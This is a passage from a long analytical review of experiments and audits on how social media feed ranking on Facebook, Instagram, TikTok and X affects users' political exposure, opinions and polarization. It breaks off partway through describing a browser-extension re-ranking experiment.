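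Real users may have less immediate influence over their recommendations than they think. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied 68 people's browsing sessions and 2.65 million videos from donated histories. They found that recommendations became more individual over months but did not reflect what a user had just done, contrary to the common belief that a like or a share changes the next few videos. However, the participants browsed on TikTok's website, so the fault that affected the 2025 bots may have affected their likes too.

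All these studies used data from before an American entity acquired TikTok's US operation and before new terms of service took effect in January 2026, so they may not describe the feed that Americans see now.

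## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on real Facebook and Instagram feeds, whereas the studies of YouTube and TikTok left real users' recommendations unchanged. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and recruited 15 other researchers. They worked with Meta's staff to alter volunteers' feeds in several ways, including turning the ranking off, and surveyed the volunteers about politics before and after the vote.

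### Three months of newest posts first

Andrew Guess and colleagues published the chronological feed experiment in *Science* in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking.

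People used the apps less without the ranking. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the project's own announcement, compares participants with the average American who uses the platform each month. The control group, which kept the ranked feed, spent 73% more time than that average, and the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the cut as 73%, which appears to be a misreading of the control group's figure. Some of the time went to competitors. Iyer reports increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube.

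The mix of posts changed too. This table applies the announcement's percentage changes to the average shares it gives:

| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | no decrease |

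Facebook's ranking therefore increased the share of uncivil posts in people's feeds, as its critics suspected, but it reduced the shares of political content and content from untrustworthy sources. People also spent less time reading their feeds with the ranking off. If they scrolled at the same pace as before, the total amount of political content they saw on Facebook fell by about 9% (1.152 × 0.79 = 0.91), while the amount of content from untrustworthy sources rose by about a third.

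Guess and colleagues had predicted that a chronological feed would make people less polarized and less informed about the campaign. They found no statistically significant change on either platform in affective polarization, polarization on the issues, political knowledge or turnout.

### How much of a Facebook feed comes from the same political side

The null result may be because the ranking adds little to a feed's political one-sidedness. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured this one-sidedness for all American adults who used Facebook at least monthly, with data from the three months before the experiments began. Meta's software gave each user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on their activity. Each Page or group got its audience's average score. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those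 at 0.6 or above as conservative.

The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from "cross-cutting" ones, meaning sources on the other side. The rest came from sources in the middle. Users differed considerably:

| Share of content from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

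So about a fifth of users, or tens of millions of people, were in something like an echo chamber. Most of what they saw was not about politics. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. Because the method scores sources rather than posts, a baby photo from one conservative counts as like-minded content when another conservative sees it.

In the chronological experiment, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the control group's feeds and 48.1% of the chronological feeds, according to Iyer. Most of the one-sidedness remained without the ranking, so it must have come from the friends, Pages and groups that people were already connected to. The share from cross-cutting sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from sources in the middle rose from about 26% to 33%. Facebook's ranking apparently favoured politically committed sources of both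 kinds over those in the middle.

Another paper from the project, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, gives the ranking a somewhat larger role. It followed links to political news through the feeds of 208 million users and compared three audiences for each link: people who could have seen it, people who did see it, and people who clicked on it or reacted. Liberals and conservatives were more separated at each stage. The step from "could have seen" to "saw" includes the effect of ranking, but also depends on when people open the app and how far they scroll. Links to political news were only 3.9% of what people saw, so their audiences could be strongly segregated even if the effect on the whole feed was small.

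### Fewer like-minded sources, and no reshares

Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether like-minded content polarizes people. They pushed down everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups for half of 23,377 Facebook users, as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The treated group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. The change reduced the like-minded share from 53.7% to 36.2%.

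Sources in the middle filled more of the space left by like-minded posts, rising from 25.6% to 35.9% of the feed. Cross-cutting sources, those from the other side, rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. People also partly resisted the change. They were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to cross-cutting ones.

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly. These included affective polarization, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims that favoured their party. The researchers also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or low digital literacy, and found none in 272 tests.

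A third experiment removed reshared posts, which carry most of the political news on Facebook. Political news' share of people's feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. Participants knew less about the news afterward, though this effect wasn't statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all Facebook users. Polarization didn't change significantly.

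The loss of knowledge suggests that the surveys could detect an effect of changing the feed when there was one. It also shows the downside of treating virality purely as a source of misinformation, since removing reshares took away a good deal of accurate news too.

### What the null results rule out

The null results rule out only effects outside the ranges compatible with the data. Nyhan and colleagues published these ranges for the experiment on like-minded sources. The chronological experiment had a similar number of Facebook users, ran on the same dates and measured many of the same outcomes, so these ranges are a reasonable guide to what it could detect, though its own may differ.

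For seven of the eight attitudes, the estimated effect was between −0.03 and 0.03 SD, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction. The eighth was how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The estimate for it was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. If the effect is real, it would be evidence against the echo chamber theory, because people who saw less like-minded content became slightly more consistent partisans.

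Across all eight, Nyhan and colleagues confidently exclude effects of 0.12 SD or more. That sounds negligible, but affective polarization changes slowly. Surveys usually measure it as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put its average growth in the United States at about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a change of 0.96 degrees amounted to 0.03 SD, which implies that one SD is about 32 degrees. On that rough conversion:

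0.1 SD × 32 = 3.2 degrees, or about five years of growth

A limit of 0.1 SD would therefore not rule out an effect that a historian might consider important. But the experiment measured affective polarization more precisely than that. Among the participants, before any weighting, it could usually have detected an effect of 0.019 SD, or 0.6 degrees. So the evidence is strong that the change did not noticeably affect hostility between the parties, at least for people like those who took part. The evidence on some other attitudes is less precise. For votes, the researchers planned a sample that could detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points among likely voters, but many elections are decided by less than that.

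The limits also apply only to the change the researchers made, which cut like-minded content by about a third. If effects grow in proportion to the change, removing all like-minded content could have an effect three times as large, with an upper limit of about 0.37 SD. There is no sign in the data of an effect that big, but the experiment can't rule it out without an assumption about how effects add up.

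The political part of the change was smaller still. Treated users saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 13.5% of those were political, as in participants' feeds overall, they missed about seven political posts from their own side each day, while also hearing about the election on television and in conversation. Nyhan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they note that an increase might have a larger effect.

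### The emergency measures

The control group saw Facebook's ordinary feed for only part of the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, and that readers would wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

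The evidence came from a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users saw links to more than a thousand news sources. Between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Meta then went back to its earlier ranking, according to University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024).

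Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This answers only part of the criticism, because the caveat is about applying the findings to other algorithms, while Bagchi and colleagues object that the control group's own algorithm changed partway through.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the experiment, untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of ranked feeds and 4.4% of chronological ones, a rise of 69%. Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and affected only ranked feeds. They were in force for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so without them the ranked share would have been:

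2.6% ÷ (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) = 3.0%

The chronological feed would then have raised the share by about 46% instead of 69%. Even if the measures had applied on all 91 days, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 3.4%, and the chronological feed would still have raised it by about 28%. On these assumptions, the emergency measures explain only part of the difference. To explain all of it, they would have needed to cut untrustworthy content by 41% throughout the experiment.

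This calculation is uncertain for three reasons. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any source with two or more reports against it. False claims also probably surged after the election, so the measures may have cut exposure by more than the 24% seen in the data. Finally, nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

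It is harder to judge how the measures affected the null results on attitudes. They widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, so if such content polarizes people, the experiment had a better chance than usual of showing it. But the chronological feed also reduced uncivil content, which may have made people less polarized. The two effects could have cancelled out, though they might not have under Facebook's normal ranking. The other two Facebook experiments have the same problem, because they report identical figures for the control group and apparently used the same people as controls. The three experiments are therefore not fully independent evidence.

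### Meta's part in the research

Meta started the partnership, supplied the data and contributed 12 of the chronological feed paper's co-authors. It could refuse a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block publication. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over the analysis and the text. The researchers registered their plans before they saw the data. In a related experiment that removed political ads, Meta wrote the code that processed the raw platform data, and the outside researchers reviewed and approved it, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. That experiment also found no effect on polarization.

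The project appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to observe the collaboration. Iyer reports that Wagner concluded the studies were rigorous and carefully checked, but that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that he also warned that the first four papers might get most of the public attention even if later ones found larger effects.

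These facts make it unlikely that Meta suppressed or altered a result. But the company still influenced which questions were asked and controlled the platform while the experiments ran. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could improve its ranking while researchers are watching, because platforms don't have to register algorithm changes the way academics have to register their plans in advance. They offer no evidence that Meta improved its ranking in 2020 because it was being studied.

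### Three months, one person at a time

The experiments were long for persuasion research but short compared with the years that most participants had already spent on Facebook. Ranking may already have shaped their views and their choice of friends and Pages, which stayed in place when it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues later investigated this possibility on X. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects varied with users' age or with how long they had been on Facebook. This is only weak reassurance, because even the newest members in 2020 had friends and groups that Facebook had helped them find.

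The experiment changed only the participants' feeds, and everyone else's stayed ranked. People with a chronological feed still saw what their friends shared, much of which those friends had found in ranked feeds. Politicians and publishers kept writing posts to suit the algorithm. If Facebook switched off ranking for the whole country, the posts might change, and so might the news coverage and conversations that follow from them. An experiment that changes individual people's feeds can't measure these effects, however many people it includes. Researchers would have to switch whole communities to a different feed and compare them with communities that kept the old one.

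It is unclear whether switching the whole country to a chronological feed would have a larger effect. The switch could remove an incentive to post outrage, but it would also reward accounts for posting constantly. The null results are good evidence about what an individual can expect from changing their own settings, but much weaker evidence about what ranking has done to American politics.

The volunteers were also unusual. Of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation, 1.3% agreed to take part. They used Facebook more than most people, and over half were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers weighted the volunteers' answers to match Facebook's users, but weighting corrects only for measured traits.

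### Paying people to leave

In 2018, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues ran a more drastic test by paying people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the midterm elections. Political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations on a combined index (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Hostility towards the other party fell by about two degrees on the feeling thermometer, but this estimate was less certain and was compatible with no change.

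The 2020 project repeated the test with more than ten times as many people. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before election day. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving and the comparison measured the effect of five more weeks away.

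Some people who were paid to leave logged back in. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, the researchers essentially divided the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in how much they used the platform. For example, if the group paid to leave used Facebook on a fifth as many days as the control group, and the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.04 SD, the estimated effect would be 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.05 SD.

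Leaving Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero, with narrow margins of error, on affective polarization, issue polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. People who left either platform took part in politics less, mainly because they did less online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

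The 2020 result on polarization deserves more weight than the 2018 one because the sample was much larger. The earlier finding could still be right, since attitudes may have been easier to shift in a midterm year than in a presidential election when affective polarization was at a record high and news about the candidates was everywhere. Also, few people accept such offers. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, and about one in 530 ended up in the main analysis.

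Leaving the platform removes the friends, the adverts and the habit of scrolling along with the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate what the algorithm does. But they make it harder to argue that the chronological feed was too mild a change to show an effect. If using Facebook in the autumn of 2020 had been making people much more hostile to the other party, five weeks without it should have made some difference.

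Deactivation had clearer effects on outcomes other than partisan attitudes. In the 2020 study, leaving Facebook did not significantly change an overall index of knowledge, but further analysis suggested that people who left knew less about general news and possibly believed less misinformation. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a later deactivation experiment in France that found both effects. Americans who left Facebook or Instagram in 2020 also felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram.

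## X: switching the ranking on

Meta's experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years. Researchers could test the reverse on X, because many users had chosen the chronological feed and some could be paid to switch to the ranked one. Earlier audits had already measured what the ranking added to people's feeds.

### Audits of Twitter's ranking

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compares this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with users of the ranked feed. It measures *amplification*, the percentage by which ranking increased the proportion of users who saw a set of tweets, so 100% means that ranking doubled that proportion.

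They applied this measure to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

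Among individual politicians, however, amplification was not significantly associated with party. Both findings can be true because a party's total audience depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each pair shares an audience of 100 people without ranking. If ranking doubles every politician's audience to 200, a party whose politicians still share an audience reaches 200 people, while a party whose politicians' audiences no longer overlap reaches 400.

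As in Meta's experiments, people without ranking still saw posts that others had found in ranked feeds, so these figures probably understate ranking's effect. Huszár and colleagues couldn't determine why the right gained more.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The users then rated every tweet without knowing which feed it came from. They judged the ranked tweets more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier by 0.47. Overall, they liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, but they liked the ranked political tweets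 less than the newest political tweets.

Participants also felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents after reading a ranked tweet. That was an immediate reaction to a single tweet, so it is weak evidence about whether months of such tweets make people more hostile.

Whom an account follows may influence its feed more than ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter's 2022 election coverage, found that ranking had smaller effects on partisan slant and low-quality information than whom an account followed. But Milli and colleagues pointed out that people tend to follow accounts they come across in the ranked feed. Over time, their chronological feed would then reflect the ranking too, and comparing the two feeds would miss part of the ranking's effect.

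### What the ranked feed contained in 2023

Gauthier and colleagues, working without X's involvement, could look for that hidden part. When their experiment began in July 2023, 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% were using the chronological one. Randomly assigning people to one feed or the other created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed were assigned to the ranked feed, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed were assigned to the chronological one. The rest stayed on the feed they were already using.

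A language model labelled the posts that participants' browser extensions had saved from both feeds, by political leaning and by type of account:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
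| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

The last column adjusts for differences between users, so it doesn't exactly match the other two.

The loss of news was by far the largest political change. A separate audit, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), also found less news in the ranked timeline, but the news was of better quality.

Ranking tilted feeds modestly toward conservative posts, adding about three conservative posts and one liberal one per 100. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, presumably because 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

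Ranking also strongly favoured popular posts. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the system promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The data are consistent with his explanation but can't rule out deliberate favouritism. Musk's ownership is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the tilt that Huszár and colleagues found in 2020 predates it.

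### Opinions moved in only one direction

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about their policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. These are the average answers after seven weeks:

| Answer | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
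| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the ranking on moved users' policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Both intervals include a barely detectable effect and one nearly twice as large as the estimate.

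The effect on the whole country would be smaller. About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to a Pew figure that the philosopher Belén Laspra cited to Science Media Centre Spain. If ranking raised the share of these users who call the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, the national share would rise by about 1.2 points. Even that is probably too high, because the experiment included only people who used X at least several times a month.

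Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The estimate for the combined index was 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, with a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from its p-value. If leaving the ranked feed fully reversed the effect of joining it, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

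Switching the ranking on or off did not significantly change an index of partisanship and affective polarization. The estimate for switching it on was −0.004 SD, with an implied range of about −0.04 to 0.03. The index covers only 3,337 people, 68% of them Democrats, and the sample sizes suggest that it left out independents. Opinions on policy and current events changed almost entirely among Republicans and independents, so the index mostly covers people whose opinions on these topics the feed had not changed. The result is therefore better evidence that the feed didn't make Democrats more hostile to Republicans than that it didn't make anyone more hostile to the other party.

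Democrats' opinions barely moved, even though their feeds changed more than those of Republicans and independents. Ranking raised the conservative share of the political posts people saw from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This fits Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Democrats received more conservative messages but were presumably inclined to reject them. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

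### How solid the main effect is

The headline result depends on 1,206 of the 4,965 participants, in two groups of about 600. The researchers could confirm that the groups began with similar backgrounds and party loyalties. But they asked about policy and current events only at the end, so they could not confirm that the groups began with the same opinions on Ukraine or Trump.

Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely. If the feed had no effect, a gap in the combined index at least as large as the one observed would occur about 0.4% of the time. The evidence for the individual results is weaker, with probabilities of around 2% for policy priorities and the Trump investigations. Together, the results are fairly strong evidence of an effect, but a replication would be valuable.

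The researchers also had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they used the assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, slightly below the 89% observed among people with the extension. False reports could not have created the main result, which is an intention-to-treat effect and so compares people by the feed they were assigned, but they would make it harder to know how much exposure produced it.

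About 22% of people who completed the first survey did not complete the last. The dropout rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who kept theirs. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

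### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had expected some effect on opinions, but not one so clearly in a single direction. They looked for an explanation in the accounts people followed.

The researchers propose that the ranked feed introduces users to new accounts, some of which they follow. Switching to the chronological feed later stops the algorithm from choosing posts, but users still see posts from the accounts they followed through the ranked feed. This could also help explain why turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable political effect.

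The researchers could see whom 2,387 participants followed because those participants had shared their usernames. Of these, 556 had started on the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts than those who stayed (0.17 SD), and more conservative activists in particular (0.18 SD). They didn't follow more liberal accounts. People who switched the ranking off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

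The researchers then looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for those switched to the ranked feed for the seven weeks than for those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since a chronological feed can change only if people follow different accounts or those accounts post different things. But the comparison involves only about 150 people if a quarter of the 599 who supplied feeds at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample.

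It is also unclear how common the new follows were. According to the paper, the share of people who followed any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. If so, fewer than one person in 25 gained a first conservative account, far too few to raise the average feed's conservative share by 9 points. The percentages may instead be the average share of followed accounts that were conservative, which would fit the feed data better.

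A larger gap is that the researchers never switched the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people. Their evidence that the effect persists comes from a different group, who had used the ranked feed before the experiment and whose opinions did not change when they left it. Those people might have kept their opinions, such as scepticism of Zelensky, without seeing any more posts from the accounts they had followed. The evidence shows fairly well that ranking can change whom people follow, but it doesn't show that these accounts keep their opinions from changing back.

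### Whether chronological users are different

The asymmetry may instead arise because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Users on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were more likely than users of the ranked feed to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%). They were also slightly older and used X more often. Perhaps such users respond more to a new feed, and the ranking would never have had much effect on users of the ranked feed.

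Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other's background, which hardly changed the results. They also used people's backgrounds to estimate how likely each was to have started on the chronological feed, and found that this likelihood did not predict how strongly a person responded.

Both tests can address only traits the researchers measured. The second test may also have had little chance of finding anything, because the groups had such similar backgrounds that the estimates probably didn't vary much. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

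The table of opinions gives some support to their explanation. Three of the four groups gave similar answers, and the exception was the group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout. A lasting effect of ranking would produce this pattern, because the other three groups had all used the ranked feed at some point. If chronological users were simply more responsive, it would be a coincidence that those who switched ended up level with the people who started on the ranked feed. But comparisons between people who started on different feeds are not randomized, and chance could also produce a single unusual group.

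Twitter's 1% control group offered a nearly ideal way to settle this. Its members had been randomly assigned to go without ranking, and by 2020 they had done so for four years. A survey comparing their opinions with those of other users would have avoided the problem of self-selection, but Huszár and colleagues measured only which tweets reached users.

### Later audits of the tilt

The best later evidence on content comes from Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 automated accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, which had ages, locations and political views based on American survey data. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow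 its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both feeds, so the researchers could compare what the same "user" saw in each:

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
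| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |

An increase of 23.3% is about 3.5 more right-leaning posts in every 100, close to the three extra posts that Gauthier and colleagues found with real users a year earlier. Ranking increased right-leaning content by similar amounts for left-leaning personas (22%) and right-leaning ones (25%). It reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning personas and had no clear effect on it for left-leaning ones. If the system had only matched posts to each user's politics, left-leaning personas would have seen more left-leaning content.

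These accounts were new, and the language model may not behave like the people it imitated. It also chose the first accounts to follow from X's list of suggestions, so X's software influenced even the chronological feed. And the audit took place just as Trump won an election, when right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another audit with automated accounts during the same election campaign, seems to conflict with this. It found that left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning users and less of right-leaning ones, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. If anything, the increase was slightly larger on the left. But its baseline was politically balanced accounts instead of a chronological feed. If X promoted conservative posts to everyone, the balanced accounts would see more of them too, and the comparison would not show the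 tilt. Both audits may therefore be right, since a system can personalize politics and also favour one side overall.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often 436 German politicians posted with how often they appeared in the ranked feeds of two automated accounts. Politicians from the SPD, the centre-left party then leading the government, appeared 12 times less often than they posted. Two accounts are too few to establish a general pattern, and a party whose members post a lot of dull material would also do badly by this measure. The more useful finding is that only 20% of the posts in those feeds came from accounts the automated users followed, so the software chose the sources of the other 80%.

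### What ranks X's feed now

X has since changed the system substantially. According to Milli and colleagues, the April 2023 version predicted ten kinds of engagement. The current system makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and PPC Land reports that X adapted it from the Grok-1 language model.

The weights given to these predictions also change often. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, lists recent values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A like adds 0.708 points, while a click on "not interested" subtracts 55.72, up from 43.2 in August 2026. A 10% chance of a like therefore adds about 0.07 points, and a 0.13% chance of a "not interested" click cancels it. Mick notes that the public code doesn't show whether every feature is switched on.

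In July 2026, X also began giving more prominence to replies from people the user follows, according to Moon's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). That month it fixed a fault that may have put too many posts from strangers in people's main feeds, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). In October, Musk said new models would better predict how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that it was unclear when they would take effect or how much they would matter.

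None of the weights Mick lists refers to politics, but the model can still favour conservative posts if it has learned that they get more replies. The computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argued in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code is less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions openly referred to Musk's posts and to Republicans and Democrats, whereas a learned model now makes the selection. Morosini and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify how the system behaves without the trained model and the data X feeds into it.

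The audits of the tilt all used data from before X published this code in January 2026, so they can't show whether the current feed still favours conservative posts. X also now ranks the "Following" tab by default, so in a repeat of the 2023 experiment, participants assigned to a chronological feed would have to turn that ranking off and keep it off.

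## Feeds re-ranked by researchers: what deliberate steering achieves

X ranks posts by predicted engagement, so if its feed changes people's opinions, that is probably a side effect. Since 2024, researchers have reordered people's feeds specifically to change their attitudes. These experiments are the closest thing we have to a measurement of what someone who controls a feed could achieve by steering it.

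### How a browser extension changes a feed

Researchers can re-rank a platform's feed without its permission by using a browser extension, a small program that users add to their web browser and that can alter pages before they appear, as ad blockers do. When a participant opens X, the company's server sends the browser a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch and passes the text to the researchers' server, where a language model labels each post. The server then changes the batch and sends it back, and the participant sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

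*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can change a feed with a browser extension. Moving posts down or removing them is easy, because the extension already has them. Moving posts up is harder, because the extension receives only the posts the platform selected, not all those it considered. Researchers therefore often insert posts from elsewhere, such as other participants' feeds. They can also edit a post's text or the number of likes it shows.

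Language models make it possible to sort posts by what they mean, whereas Nyhan and colleagues sorted Facebook posts only by their source.

### How much position matters

Reordering can work only if position affects what people look at. In the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, participants had two minutes to choose up to three posts that they wanted to read more about. Posts in the lower half had 40% lower odds of being chosen. If 25% of people would choose a post at the top, cutting the odds by 40% takes them from 0.33 to 0.20, which lowers the chance to 17%. The post would lose a third of its readers. Showing or hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments made no significant difference.

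Position probably matters more in a real feed, because people often stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts. An experiment on X moved some posts much further down and measured how many people still saw them.

### More or less hostility on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. The 5% minimum excluded about a quarter of the people screened.

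*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, explains the method. One model picked out the political posts, and another, GPT-3.5, checked each for eight signs of hostility, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. These made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

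After three days of ordinary use, participants spent seven days in one of two separate experiments, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts down by a number of places that depended on their original position and how many signs they showed:

places moved = position × signs × 10

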